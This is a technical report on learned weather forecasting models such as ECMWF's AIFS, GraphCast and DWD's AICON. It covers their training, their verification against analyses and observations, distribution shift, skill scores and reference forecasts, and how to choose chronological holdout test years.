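# Weather forecasting as a test case for AI systems whose environment changes slowly

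## How a learned weather forecast is made and checked each day

Weather forecasting means calculating the atmosphere's future state from an estimate of its present state. Since the 1950s, weather services have done this with physics-based models, computer programs that divide the atmosphere into a grid of cells and solve the equations of motion and heat for each cell in short time steps. In the past few years, researchers have developed learned weather models, which instead use rules fitted statistically to past weather data. Learned models now rival or outperform physics-based ones on many standard measures of accuracy, with a small fraction of the computing power.

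Learned weather models also depend on the past in a way that physics-based models largely do not. The equations of motion still hold as the climate warms, but a rule fitted to the weather of 1979 to 2022 may not. The satellites and software that supply the model's input also keep changing. Hospitals and banks that use AI systems have a similar problem, because they also fit models to old records and apply them as conditions slowly change. Weather forecasters have the advantage that they can compare every forecast with what happened, usually within days.

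A well-documented case is the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), which the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs alongside its physics-based model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS). ECMWF is an intergovernmental organisation that makes global forecasts for its member states. One version of AIFS, AIFS Single, produces one forecast per run. The other, AIFS ENS, produces an ensemble of 51 slightly different forecasts (ECMWF, 2025) so that users can see the range of possible outcomes.

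### One forecast, step by step

A forecast begins with an analysis, the best estimate of the atmosphere's state at a given moment. Observations alone cannot supply one, because they are sparse over oceans, deserts and the poles, and because satellites measure radiation, from which scientists must infer temperature and humidity. ECMWF therefore takes a short forecast that the IFS made a few hours earlier and corrects it with the new observations. *From observations to forecasts* (ECMWF, 2026) outlines this procedure, called data assimilation. According to *From space to forecast* (Modigliani, Sandu and colleagues, 2026), ECMWF receives around 800 million observations a day and makes about 60 million of them available to the IFS after quality control, most of them from some 90 satellite instruments.

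AIFS starts from the finished analysis, which ECMWF first converts to a coarser grid with points about 31 km apart. The input covers temperature, wind, humidity and other quantities at a series of heights, together with surface conditions such as sea temperature and soil moisture. The model takes two such states, the current one and the one from six hours before, and calculates the state six hours ahead. If x stands for an analysed state, x̂ for a forecast state and f for the model, the first three steps are:

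x̂(t+6) = f( x(t−6), x(t) )  
x̂(t+12) = f( x(t), x̂(t+6) )  
x̂(t+18) = f( x̂(t+6), x̂(t+12) )

From the third step on, the weather in the input comes entirely from the model's own output. Meteorologists call this rollout. A forecast to day 15 takes sixty steps, and an error in an early step carries into all the later ones. This is one reason accuracy falls as the lead time (how far ahead the forecast is made) grows.

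AIFS forecasts rainfall, cloud cover and sunshine at the surface at every step, but does not use them as input for the next step. Its input at every step also includes the shape of the terrain, the time of day and the season, which it does not output because nobody needs to forecast them.

No step in this chain solves an equation of physics, and early versions sometimes gave impossible answers, such as negative rainfall. *AIFS Single 1.1.0* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2026) describes a final layer that sets any negative rainfall to zero and limits rain from convective showers to a fraction of the total. Because ECMWF also applied this layer during training, it improved the rain forecasts beyond correcting impossible values. A ten-day forecast takes about two and a half minutes on one graphics processor. ECMWF runs the ensemble every day at 00, 06, 12 and 18 UTC.

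### How ECMWF trained it

Training a learned weather model requires a long, consistent record of the atmosphere. The analyses that ECMWF made for its daily forecasts are a poor choice for most of this record because the software that produced them changed repeatedly. A reanalysis avoids this problem by recomputing the analyses of past decades with one fixed system. Most learned weather models, including AIFS, use ECMWF's reanalysis ERA5. ERA5 is still not fully consistent, because the number of satellite observations that go into it has grown greatly since 1979.

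AIFS Single 1.1, the version that Moldovan and colleagues document, was trained in two phases. In the first, the model received pairs of ERA5 states from 1979 to 2022 and produced the state six hours later. The training program compared the result with the ERA5 state for that time and adjusted the model's parameters to reduce the squared difference. It did this 260,000 times, with 16 examples each time. The weight of an upper-air error was the pressure at that height divided by 1,000 hectopascals, with a minimum of 0.2, so an error at the height with half the atmosphere's mass below it counted about half as much as one near the ground.

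The second phase was fine-tuning, a much shorter round of about 7,900 parameter adjustments on ECMWF's operational analyses from 2016 to 2022. Live forecasts start from operational analyses rather than ERA5, and the two differ statistically, so the model needed training on the kind of input it would get in use. It also needed training on its own output, so the developers began with forecasts of a single six-hour step and lengthened them one step at a time to twelve steps, or 72 hours, correcting the parameters for errors along the whole chain.

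The previous version did its rollout training on ERA5 and switched to operational analyses only at the end, using two years of them. Doing the rollout training directly on operational analyses was simpler, took less computing, and gave better forecasts. Overall accuracy rose by 4 to 6 per cent, and a controlled comparison showed that most of the gain in the upper air came from the additional training data.

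Learned models trained on squared error blur storms at long lead times because blurring can lower their average error. Squared error penalizes a slightly misplaced storm twice, once where the storm occurred and once where the model wrongly predicted it. ECMWF trained the ensemble version on a probabilistic score instead.

Once training ends, the model is frozen, meaning its parameters stay fixed until ECMWF releases another version. The second version of AIFS ENS, which went live on 12 May 2026, was fine-tuned on operational data from 2018 to 2024. A forecast it issues in late 2026 therefore uses no weather data more recent than 2024, except for the two states from which it starts.

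### After the forecast goes out

The twelfth step of a forecast that starts from Monday's 00 UTC analysis describes the atmosphere at 00 UTC on Thursday. On Thursday, ECMWF combines measurements from satellites, weather stations, balloons, ships and aircraft into a new analysis, which is used both to start Thursday's forecast and to check Monday's. A program takes the difference between Monday's forecast and the new analysis at each grid point. The average of these differences is the bias, which shows, for instance, whether the forecasts run too cold. The square root of the average squared difference is the root-mean-square error (RMSE), which measures the typical size of an error. Meteorologists call this process verification. They can also compare the forecast directly with the measurements. Chantry, Clare and colleagues (2026) did both in *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* and found that the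 choice can change the result.

When a forecasting system runs four times a day, in six-hour steps out to 15 days, each new analysis provides a check on 60 earlier forecasts, made between six hours and 15 days before. That makes 240 comparisons of whole-globe states each day. These comparisons are far from independent, since today's weather resembles yesterday's and successive runs resemble each other, so a week of scores contains much less information than the same number of independent comparisons would.

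People also look at the forecasts themselves, which can reveal errors that a global average hides, such as rain where none could fall. Peter Dueben, head of Earth system modelling at ECMWF, said in an interview for MeteoWeb's *Meteo, l’intelligenza artificiale sta riscrivendo la meteorologia* (2026) that his colleagues built confidence in the learned models by examining their forecasts every day and sharing the results with other meteorologists.

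### Which services run learned models

ECMWF made AIFS Single operational on 25 February 2025 and AIFS ENS on 1 July 2025. It replaced both with version 2 on 12 May 2026, the same day it introduced a new version of the IFS (ECMWF, 2026).

The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) put its first learned model, AIGFS, into operation in December 2025. According to NOAA's *Change Log*, its developers fine-tuned GraphCast, a model that Google DeepMind had already trained, on a mixture of NOAA's own analyses and ECMWF data. In NOAA's own comparison, AIGFS predicts large-scale weather patterns and hurricane tracks better than the agency's physics-based model, and hurricane intensity about as well. NOAA also runs an ensemble version, AIGEFS, and a hybrid, HGEFS, which combines learned and physics-based forecasts.

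The German weather service, Deutscher Wetterdienst (DWD), has had its model AICON in full operational use since 2 March 2026, after technical operation from September 2025. Göcke, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *AICON*, describe several departures from the ECMWF recipe. AICON uses a 13 km grid and three-hour steps. It was trained on ICON-DREAM rather than ERA5; ICON-DREAM is a reanalysis that DWD computed with the March 2024 version of its own physics-based model, ICON. Using ICON's own reanalysis presumably made the initial gap between training data and live input smaller, but the gap will widen as DWD changes ICON. The developers tried training on chains of eight steps but gave it up because it blurred small-scale detail. In routine verification against observations, AICON is competitive with ICON, particularly for conditions near the ground in the short to medium range.

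All these systems still need a conventional analysis to start from, produced by the same software that supplies the physics-based models. ECMWF is testing a learned model that forecasts directly from observations, but it remains a prototype.

### Three sources of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Let x be the input (the two starting states) and y the outcome (the state six hours later). The training data have a joint distribution p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x), where p(x) is how often each input occurs and p(y | x) is how likely each outcome is given that input. Either factor can change, and so can the way people measure x and y.

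A warming climate gradually changes p(x), the distribution of input states. Hot states that were rare in the archive become common, and a few have no precedent in it. The atmosphere obeys the same laws as before, so a correct rule for getting from x to y would still be correct, but the fitted rule is based on few examples of these hot states. The midpoint of the ERA5 years 1979 to 2022 is the start of 2001, about 25 years before the forecasts of 2026.

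Changes in instruments and analysis software can alter the numbers that describe the atmosphere even when the atmosphere stays the same. Space agencies launch new satellites and old ones fail. When airlines grounded much of their fleet during the Covid-19 pandemic, forecasters lost aircraft measurements and forecasts became slightly less accurate. Software changes are more abrupt. After AIFS Single 1.0 went into operation, its forecasts began to show blobs of rain far from any real weather system. ECMWF (2026), whose staff named the fault "rain pox", traces it in part to a new version of the IFS that had altered the soil moisture in the starting analysis. The developers already knew that soil moisture was a weak point. Moldovan and colleagues report that they gave it little weight in training, partly because it differed between ERA5 and the operational analyses. *Implementation of AIFS v2*,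 by Clare, Hahner and colleagues, reports that the 2026 upgrade of the IFS had a larger effect, raising the older model's errors in air temperature near the ground by up to 20 per cent. Such a change also affects how forecasts are scored, since they are then compared with the new analysis.

When the relation between inputs and outcome, p(y | x), changes, the same starting state leads to a different result than it used to. This can happen in weather forecasting even though the laws of the atmosphere do not change, because a learned model's input is incomplete and anything it leaves out can drift. For example, the published list of inputs for AIFS ENS contains no greenhouse gas concentrations. Air with the same temperature and humidity loses heat to space a little more slowly now than in 1979, and none of the model's inputs directly distinguishes the two cases. Over six hours the effect is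 tiny, and this is probably the least important source of shift in weather. This kind of shift matters far more where the outcome depends on how people behave.

The sources overlap in practice. A month of worse scores may come from any of them, or from weather that was hard to predict.

### Why weather might be a good place to study slow shift

This report examines the claim that weather forecasting is an unusually good place to learn how to keep an AI system reliable while its environment slowly changes. The claim rests on five properties of weather forecasting.

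Every forecast can be checked against a new analysis, which covers the whole globe whatever the forecast predicted. Nobody has to decide which cases to follow up, and no case drops out because of what someone did with the forecast.

The outcome delay, the time between a prediction and when its correctness can be known, is little more than the forecast's lead time, which ranges from a few hours to fifteen days for the models in operation. Even the experimental model AIFS-SUBS, described in ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026), forecasts only six weeks ahead.

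A forecast does not change the weather, though a storm warning may lead people to leave the storm's path. The archived analyses used to check forecasts are themselves estimates. Each one incorporates a short IFS forecast, and therefore some of the IFS's errors, but no AIFS forecasts.

Weather services have scored forecasts in similar ways for decades. ECMWF planned from the start to evaluate AIFS with its existing operational verification tools (*AIFS*, 2024), so it did not need to invent a test for the new kind of model. Because the scoring methods have stayed similar, forecasters can judge whether a poor season is poor by historical standards, although the observations have changed a lot.

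Finally, a physics-based model runs on the same days and from the same analysis as the learned one. If both do badly in a stormy month, the weather is probably the cause, but if only the learned model does, something may have gone wrong with it. This check is imperfect because ECMWF upgrades its physics-based model, the IFS, from time to time, so the benchmark improves. A fault in the shared analysis can also make both forecasts worse without creating a difference between them. There are fewer models to compare against since May 2026, when ECMWF stopped running four learned models developed elsewhere, including GraphCast, as experiments alongside its own.

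## Choosing the truth, the score and the reference forecast

A forecast's score depends on what the weather service counts as the truth, how it turns the forecast's errors into a number, and which other forecast it uses for comparison. Any of these choices can reverse the ranking of two models. They matter even more for a frozen model in daily use, because a poor choice can hide a slow decline in the model's accuracy or make an ordinary bad winter look like a decline.

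### Analysis or observations

An analysis covers the whole globe and, like the forecast, gives averages over grid cells. Most comparisons of learned models therefore use an analysis as the truth, usually the one the model was trained on or the one its forecasts start from.

Several analyses exist, however, and they disagree most about rare events. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, counted cases of record heat over land in 2022, defined as temperatures above the highest ERA5 value for the same grid cell, month and hour of the day between 1979 and 2017. ERA5 contained 622,799 such cases, and the starting states of HRES, the IFS's single high-resolution forecast, contained 795,818. Only 317,268 appeared in both, although many of the others fell on similar days or in neighbouring cells. Resolution explains part of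 the mismatch, since ERA5's coarser grid smooths out mountains that appear in the HRES data.

How learned models ranked against the IFS ensemble depended on which analysis was used as the truth. Wessel and colleagues tested two learned ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, both adapted to HRES data. Both clearly beat the IFS when HRES was the truth. Against ERA5 the result varied with the score and the hour, and at 00 UTC the IFS gave better probabilities for records. An older model trained on ERA5 did the opposite, finishing last against HRES but clearly ahead of the IFS against ERA5. Wessel and colleagues attribute this to learned models inheriting the biases of their training data, which do not count as errors when the truth has the same biases.

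Weather stations offer a more independent check. Against observations from 5,778 stations, WeatherNext 2's forecasts of record heat at a lead time of 72 hours had a Brier score 10 per cent better than the IFS's. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability of an event and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Against HRES data, the improvement was 24 per cent, more than twice as large.

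Germany's AICON improves on the physics-based ICON much more when forecasts are scored against the analysis than against stations and balloons, but the smaller margin is not necessarily the more accurate one. Göcke and colleagues trace part of the difference to the interpolation between model height levels needed to compare a forecast with balloon measurements. AICON has far fewer levels than ICON, so interpolation adds more error to its forecasts.

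Stations have a related problem, because a thermometer measures the air at one spot while a grid cell may cover several hundred square kilometres of hills and valleys. In *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* (2025), Haiden, Janousek and colleagues take the nearest grid point and correct the temperature by 0.0065 K for each metre of difference in height. For a station 200 metres above the model's terrain, the correction is 1.3 K. This is right only on average, because valleys are often colder than the slopes above them on calm winter nights. An ECMWF presentation splits the error of temperature forecasts at stations into short-range forecast error, bias and "representativeness" error, the mismatch between point and cell. Representativeness error stays in the score however good the model becomes.

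Satellites cover the areas between weather stations but measure different quantities, and a change to a forecasting system can look like an improvement against one kind of observation and not the other. A 2021 upgrade of the IFS increased the error in cloud cover when compared with station reports. According to Haiden and colleagues, it also improved the forecast of solar radiation at the top of the atmosphere, which satellites measure, because changes in the extent and thickness of the clouds compensated for each other. Satellite products can also arrive late. The evaluation that ECMWF published in September 2025 had radiation measurements only up to March.

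Observations are independent only if the model did not train on them. Google's *WeatherNext 3* (2026) learns partly from station reports, so its developers set some stations aside for testing. They do not treat the satellite rainfall estimate IMERG as independent, because the model trains on it. The paper also notes that ECMWF usually scores against a slightly different version of its analysis, with an extra processing step that mainly affects surface temperature. Two groups that report scores "against the ECMWF analysis" may therefore be using different versions of it.

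The choice of truth is easier for someone who wants to know tomorrow's temperature in a particular town. *Five guidelines for the evaluation of site-specific medium range probabilistic temperature forecasts* recommends ground observations, because a good score against an analysis shows only that a forecast might have skill at a station. For a global model, neither truth is enough on its own, and ECMWF uses both. When choosing the configuration of its November 2024 upgrade, it balanced evidence from analyses against evidence from observations, because the two did not always agree in the tropics.

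### What the usual scores measure

Let f be a forecast value, o the value that counts as the truth, and e = f − o the error. In formulas, bias and RMSE are

bias = mean(e)  
RMSE = √ mean(e²)

where the mean runs over days and places, and each grid point counts in proportion to the area of its cell. Every error consists of the bias plus a remainder e′ that averages zero. Squaring and averaging gives bias² + 2 · bias · mean(e′) + mean(e′²), and the middle term vanishes. What is left is

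RMSE² = bias² + variance of the errors

This identity explains why a headline score can barely change when forecasts drift systematically. Suppose a model's temperature errors have no bias and a standard deviation of 2.00 K, and every forecast then becomes 0.35 K colder. The RMSE rises to √(2.00² + 0.35²) = √4.1225, or about 2.03 K, an increase of only 1.5 per cent.

The bias is also easier to detect than the rise in RMSE. With 400 independent errors, the standard error of the estimated bias is 2.00/√400 = 0.10 K, so a bias of 0.35 K is 3.5 times its standard error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the standard error of the RMSE is about 0.07 K, more than twice the rise that the drift causes. Real forecast errors are not independent, so a service needs many more than 400 of them, but the bias is still easier to detect.

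A model that is 0.35 K too cold at night and 0.35 K too warm by day has no average bias over 24 hours. Haiden and colleagues therefore track day and night temperatures in Europe separately. They also report the bias and the standard deviation of the errors as separate curves, because a uniform cold bias does not change the standard deviation.

Forecasters usually express quality relative to another forecast. If S is a score for which lower is better,

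skill = 1 − S / S_ref

where S_ref is the score of the reference forecast on the same days. A skill of 1 means a perfect forecast, 0 means no improvement on the reference, and a negative value means a worse forecast. A model with an RMSE of 1.80 K against a reference with 2.00 K has a skill of 10 per cent. With the mean squared error instead of its root, the same two forecasts give 1 − 3.24/4.00, or 19 per cent. A skill percentage is hard to interpret unless the author names both the score and the reference.

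An ensemble needs a score for the whole set of forecasts. The usual one is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

CRPS = mean |xᵢ − o| − ½ mean |xᵢ − xⱼ|

Here xᵢ and xⱼ are members of the ensemble. The first term measures how far the members lie from the truth, and the second rewards spread, so that an ensemble does not score better merely because its members are close together. For a single forecast the second term is zero and the score is the average absolute error.

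### Why squared error rewards smooth forecasts

The blurring of storms in models trained on squared error follows from the arithmetic of the score. If c is the forecast and o the uncertain outcome, the expected squared error is

E[(o − c)²] = Var(o) + (E[o] − c)²

The forecaster cannot change the first term, and the second is zero when c equals the average of all possible outcomes. Suppose a storm will bring winds of 20 m/s to one of two towns, with equal probability, and leave the other calm. A forecast that puts the storm over one town is exactly right half the time and wrong by 20 m/s at both towns the other half, which gives an RMSE of about 14 m/s. A forecast of 10 m/s for both towns is always wrong by 10 m/s, so its RMSE is only 10 m/s, even though it describes weather that cannot happen.

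Learned models with a single output therefore have an advantage over a single physics-based run on this score. Wessel and colleagues object to comparing the two because the learned forecast estimates an average, while the physics-based run is one physically possible course of the weather. Haiden and colleagues compared forecasts of the 500 hPa height, a standard measure of the large-scale flow about 5.5 km up, and found that AIFS Single and GraphCast lay between the IFS's single forecast and the smoother average of its ensemble. Some of the learned models' lead on RMSE probably comes from smoothness, though the comparison does not show how much.

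Using a smoother analysis as the truth can also lower a forecast's RMSE. For winds in the tropics, each forecasting centre's error depends strongly on how it makes its analysis. ECMWF does not lead two days ahead at a height of about 1.5 km when each centre is scored against its own analysis, but it has the smallest overall error when they are scored against observations, where smoothness helps less.

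Bröcker, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of AI–based environmental forecasting systems*, ask whether it is circular to train a model on a score and then evaluate it with the same score. They leave the question open, since using a different score might put the model at an unfair disadvantage. They are firmer in advising that learned models be tested on criteria where they do badly. Developers have little incentive to look for such criteria, and because these are hard to find automatically, people still have to inspect the maps.

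A probabilistic score such as CRPS removes the incentive to blur forecasts, because an ensemble gets the best expected score when its spread matches the real uncertainty. Rain is still hard to score. *WeatherBench Probability* (2022), a benchmark for learned ensembles, reports RMSE and CRPS for rain but calls both poor choices, because they penalize a misplaced shower twice.

### References that move and references that stay fixed

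The simplest reference is climatology, the average weather for the place and date. ECMWF uses it in one of its main scores, the anomaly correlation, which measures how well forecast departures from climatology match the observed ones. ECMWF reports the lead time at which this correlation falls below 80 per cent. In a warming climate, the choice of years to average affects the score. An average over 1979 to 2017 is now too cold in most places, so a forecast appears more skilful against it without having improved.

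The definition of an extreme raises the same problem. ECMWF counts a windy or wet day as extreme if it falls in the top 5 per cent of a moving 15-year sample at that station, whereas Wessel and colleagues kept their thresholds fixed at 1979–2017 values. As the climate warms, heat extremes become more common under fixed thresholds but stay near 5 per cent under moving ones. Someone watching for decline has to know which kind of threshold was used, since a model may do worse because the set of cases has changed.

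The error of a persistence forecast, which assumes the weather will stay as it is, measures how changeable a period was. Haiden and colleagues plot this error beside that of the six-day forecast. In the year to mid-2025, the six-day forecast's error reached a record low in both hemispheres. In the south, the persistence error also fell slightly, so weather that was easier to forecast probably helped. In the north, the persistence error rose, which makes the improvement there more convincing.

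A physics-based model is a much stronger reference, but ECMWF keeps improving it. Its November 2024 upgrade cut the IFS ensemble's CRPS for winter temperatures near the ground in the northern hemisphere by 11 per cent one day ahead and 2 per cent ten days ahead. Such improvements lower a learned model's skill score even if its own errors stay the same. In the example above, if the reference improves from 2.00 K to 1.90 K while the learned model stays at 1.80 K, its skill falls from 10 to about 5 per cent. In practice, ECMWF's learned models lead the IFS by about a third of a forecast day, and the gap tends to shrink unless the developers retrain them on newer analyses. The IFS now has slightly more upper-air skill than Pangu-Weather, Huawei's learned model. Comparing a learned model with the IFS helps a service decide which forecast to use, but it cannot show whether the learned model has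 got worse.

As a reference, ECMWF runs ordinary forecasts with the fixed physics-based system behind its reanalysis. Because the software stays the same, most of the year-to-year change in their errors comes from how predictable the weather was. For more than a decade the reference was ERA-Interim, the predecessor of ERA5. Its grid spacing was still 80 km when HRES had reached 9 km, and it could not respond to some changes in the observing system. By 2016 ERA-Interim and HRES were reacting differently to the same weather, especially near the ground.

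In *ERA5 aids in forecast performance monitoring*, Haiden, Janousek and Hersbach tested whether ERA5 was a better reference than ERA-Interim. They correlated the daily RMSE of HRES five-day temperature forecasts outside the tropics with that of each reference, from June 2014 to October 2016. They first subtracted the average score of each HRES version so that upgrades would not distort the result. ERA-Interim accounted for 80 per cent of the day-to-day variance in HRES scores, and ERA5 for 88 per cent. Using ERA5 therefore leaves about a third (√0.12) of the original random variation, measured as a standard deviation. ERA5 runs on a 31 km grid and uses an IFS version that ECMWF replaced in November 2016, so it too will become less representative.

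Comparing forecasts with a fixed reference, ERA5, has already changed how some results are interpreted. ECMWF's rain forecasts began to score worse in 2022, but ERA5's scores fell too, so Haiden and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to the weather. The scores have since recovered. For tropical cyclones, the average error in a storm's predicted position three days ahead recently fell to a record low of just under 150 km, but the error relative to ERA5 had hardly changed for several years. The record was partly due to a season of predictable storms.

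Ensembles need a reference with probabilities, which a single ERA5 forecast lacks. ECMWF therefore places a normal distribution around the ERA5 forecast, using the mean and standard deviation of that forecast's errors over the previous 30 days. In *Forecast performance 2025*, Haiden and Chevallier show the IFS ensemble's skill against this reference, and ECMWF's advisory committee judged the 2024 upgrade relative to ERA5. Because the 30-day window keeps updating, the reference adjusts to slow changes in its own bias, so the comparison is steady but not completely fixed.

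ERA5 forecasts can also reveal faults in the operational analysis that AIFS and the IFS share. Because ERA5 forecasts start from ERA5's own analyses, many such faults would show up as a gap between them and the operational forecasts.

### How independent the truth is

The short IFS forecast that goes into each analysis leaves some of its error there. For a single temperature, the analysis can be written as

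analysis = forecast + k · (observation − forecast)

where k lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the observation is more reliable than the forecast. Take k = 0.3 and a short forecast that is 0.35 K too cold, with observations that are right on average. The analysis is then 0.245 K too cold. Scored against it, the forecast seems to have a cold bias of only about 0.1 K. Where there are no observations k is zero, and the bias disappears from the score. Real data assimilation combines millions of values at once, but the same effect occurs.

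This effect mainly protects the IFS itself, but it also protects a learned model to the extent that the model has picked up IFS errors from its training data. Comparing two analyses does not reveal the errors they share. Gupta, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) warn in *HealDA* that ERA5 and the HRES analysis use much the same observations and similar software, so the difference between them probably understates the true error of either.

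If ECMWF replaced the IFS with AIFS in this step, AIFS would help produce the analyses used to score it. A slowly growing cold bias would pass into the analyses, and the AIFS scores would only partly show it. Retraining on those analyses would then carry the bias into the next version. The main protection is measurements from stations, balloons, aircraft and ships. Modigliani and colleagues describe them as an anchor for data assimilation and a means of detecting bias in satellite instruments.

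HealDA is an example of how large such effects can be. It is a learned system, trained on ERA5, that turns observations directly into an analysis without a short forecast. Its 500 hPa height differs from ERA5 about twice as much as the HRES analysis does, and other learned analyses have similar weaknesses. Gupta and colleagues show that scoring a learned forecast against its own blurrier analysis can improve its apparent skill by as much as a day of lead time, because a blurry truth has fewer sharp features for the forecast to miss. They estimate that a 24-hour gain takes about a decade of conventional model development, so a change in the scoring setup alone could look like a breakthrough.

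*WeatherBench Probability* recommends scoring each system against its own analysis to measure pure forecasting skill, because every forecast then starts with zero error and no model is penalized for the difference between two estimates of the starting state. This is reasonable when the analyses are about equally sharp, but it fails when one is much smoother than the other, so Gupta and colleagues score all their main results against ERA5. ERA5 is a common standard but not a neutral one, as the heat records showed. Wessel and colleagues tried to allow for this by treating the disagreement between ERA5 and HRES as random misclassification of events. With that correction, the learned ensembles beat the IFS on heat extremes whichever dataset was used as the truth.

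### Forecasts made directly from observations

ECMWF's AI-DOP (Artificial Intelligence Direct Observation Prediction) research trains models to predict later observations from past ones, without using an analysis. *GraphDOP* (2024) introduced the first full model, which uses neither reanalysis data in training nor an analysis as its starting point. The version that Boucher, Alexe and colleagues describe in *AI-DOP* takes 12 hours of measurements from satellites, stations, balloons and aircraft and predicts the measurements of the next 12 hours. It can also produce a forecast on a regular grid.

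Scoring such a model against the IFS analysis would penalize it for every IFS error it had avoided, so Boucher and colleagues scored GraphDOP against measurements taken at the surface and in the air. GraphDOP's forecasts of temperature near the ground for June 2022, in the northern hemisphere outside the tropics, started with an RMSE of 1.8 K, against 2.4 K for the IFS at the same resolution. GraphDOP's lead lasted until day 4 for temperature and ten days for wind near the ground. Higher in the atmosphere, the two were about equal for the first 24 to 36 hours, and then the IFS did better, particularly for the 500 hPa height.

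The surface result has the same problem as the HRES result for Google's ensembles. GraphDOP learns to predict what stations report, including local conditions that differ from their surroundings, whereas the IFS predicts an average over a grid cell. Part of the 0.6 K difference may therefore be representativeness error that GraphDOP has learned to correct. That correction helps people near the stations but is little evidence of better forecasts between them. The comparison also covers only one summer month. GraphDOP's errors were larger in winter, which its developers attribute partly to weather that is harder to predict and partly to a lack of observations of winter conditions, such as snow.

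ECMWF has since built a prototype that runs two AI-DOP versions every day, with grids of about 100 km and 30 km, on observations as they arrive. It archives each forecast with the observations needed to check it. The set of observations keeps changing, and this kind of model uses it as both the input and the truth. Scores from different years therefore have to be based on the same instruments, or a change in the observing network can look like a change in the model.

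## Setting aside test years that stand in for the future

To estimate how well a learned weather model will do in daily use, developers test it on a holdout, a stretch of past weather that they keep out of training. The holdout should resemble the model's task, which is to forecast weather that had not happened when training ended. In many other uses of machine learning, developers pick test examples at random from the whole dataset, but with weather this gives overly optimistic scores.

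### Why random test days leak

Suppose a developer sets aside one day in ten at random from the ERA5 archive for testing. The chance that the days before and after a test day are both test days is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent, so 99 per cent of test days have at least one neighbour in the training data. The model therefore trains on nearly the same highs, lows and fronts that appear in the test. Statisticians use the term leakage when information about the test reaches the model during training.

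Leakage can occur even if the model does not memorise whole maps, because it can fit conditions that last for weeks, such as dry soil over a continent or a fault in a satellite instrument. Those conditions are the same on the test day as on the days around it. This can happen even in a model the size of GraphCast, which has 36.7 million parameters, while one of its weather states contains about 235 million numbers.

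Setting aside whole months helps only partly, because El Niño, a warming of the tropical Pacific that shifts weather patterns around the world, lasts for months. NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) attributes a quiet Atlantic and a busy Pacific in 2026 to a very strong El Niño. A developer who held out September 2026 and trained on the rest of the year would test the model on the same El Niño that appeared in its training data for August and October.

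The split therefore has to follow the calendar, with training on earlier years, testing on later ones, and a gap between them. A 72-hour training chain that starts on 31 December ends in January. A gap of a few days would deal with that, but several months or a year is safer because El Niño can last that long. A long gap is also more realistic. AIFS ENS 2, for example, went into operation more than 16 months after its training data ended, so a test on the months right after that cutoff would have been easier than operational forecasting.

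### Which years real models use

Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *GraphCast*, developed their model on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2017 and tested it on data from 2018 onward. They split the data chronologically because nobody has future data when building a model for real use. For later versions, it is harder to tell which years are safe to test on, because fine-tuning on newer analyses uses years that were held out of the main training. Shalev and Kratzert (2024), in *Caravan MultiMet*, give the training years for two versions of GraphCast that Google fine-tuned on HRES data.

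| Model | Main training on ERA5 | Fine-tuning on ECMWF analyses | First clean test year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCast, original | 1979–2017 | none | 2018 |
| GraphCast, fine-tuned to 2021 | 1979–2017 | 2016–2021 | 2022 |
| GraphCast, fine-tuned to 2022 | 1979–2017 | 2016–2022 | 2023 |
| AIFS Single 1.1 | 1979–2022 | 2016–2022 | 2023 |
| AIFS ENS 2 | 1979–2022 | 2018–2024 | 2025 |

The year 2018 is a fair test year for only one of the three versions of GraphCast, so knowing that GraphCast trained on ERA5 up to 2017 is not enough to choose a test year.

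For AIFS ENS 2, ECMWF published scores for January to March 2026, a full year after the end of the fine-tuning data. That is a clean test, but it covers only one northern winter.

### Future observations inside the starting state

A chronological split still leaks some future information, because a reanalysis estimates the atmosphere at a given hour using observations made after that hour as well as before it. ERA5's analysis for 00 UTC uses observations from three hours before to nine hours after. A six-hour forecast that starts from this analysis predicts the atmosphere at 06 UTC, but its starting state already reflects measurements taken as late as 09 UTC. HRES, the forecasting system GraphCast was compared with, uses observations from at most three hours after its starting time.

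Lam and colleagues avoided this advantage by starting GraphCast's test forecasts only at 06 and 18 UTC, when ERA5 also uses observations from up to three hours ahead. They applied the same rule to the analyses used as the truth. This made the comparison less tidy, because ECMWF ran the 06 and 18 UTC HRES forecasts for only 3.75 days. At longer lead times, Lam and colleagues had to use HRES forecasts that started at 00 and 12 UTC, and GraphCast's measured advantage jumps at the switch.

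### A grid of cutoffs and test years

A single model tested on a single year gives one number, which mixes two things: how out of date the model was and how hard that year's weather was to predict. To separate them, a developer can train the same design several times with different cutoffs and test every version on the same set of later years. If c is the last training year and y the test year, a simple description of the error is

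error(c, y) = D(y) + A(y − c)

where D(y) is the difficulty of the year and A is the effect of the model's age. The numbers below are invented. They give the RMSE of a temperature forecast in K.

| Last training year | Tested on 2022 | Tested on 2023 | Tested on 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1.80 | 1.92 | 1.80 |
| 2019 | 1.76 | 1.88 | 1.76 |
| 2021 | 1.72 | 1.84 | 1.72 |

Each column compares versions on identical weather, and in every column two more years of age add 0.04 K to the error, or 0.02 K a year. Subtracting the age effect from each cell leaves difficulties of 1.70 K for 2022, 1.80 K for 2023 and 1.66 K for 2024. The weather of 2024 was 0.04 K easier than that of 2022, which exactly offset two years of ageing, so a developer with only the 2017 version would conclude that 2023 was a bad year and that the model had since recovered.

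The same nine numbers would also fit if 2022 and 2024 were equally hard, no model got worse with age, and moving the cutoff one year later improved a model by 0.02 K on every test year. A later cutoff might help because it adds data, as the 2021 version has four more years than the 2017 version. A developer can rule that out by giving every version the same number of years, for example 1984–2017, 1986–2019 and 1988–2021. Recent years also have better observations, which equal windows do not correct for, but an outside measure of difficulty can, such as the error of the forecasts that ECMWF runs with the fixed ERA5 system. The ambiguity hardly matters for deciding whether to use the newer version, which is better in either case, but it does matter for the claim that a frozen model is decaying.

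Each row of the grid requires a full training run, which for GraphCast took about four weeks on 32 processors. This is probably why few developers fill in more than a row or two, although Lam and colleagues did retrain GraphCast with later cutoffs.

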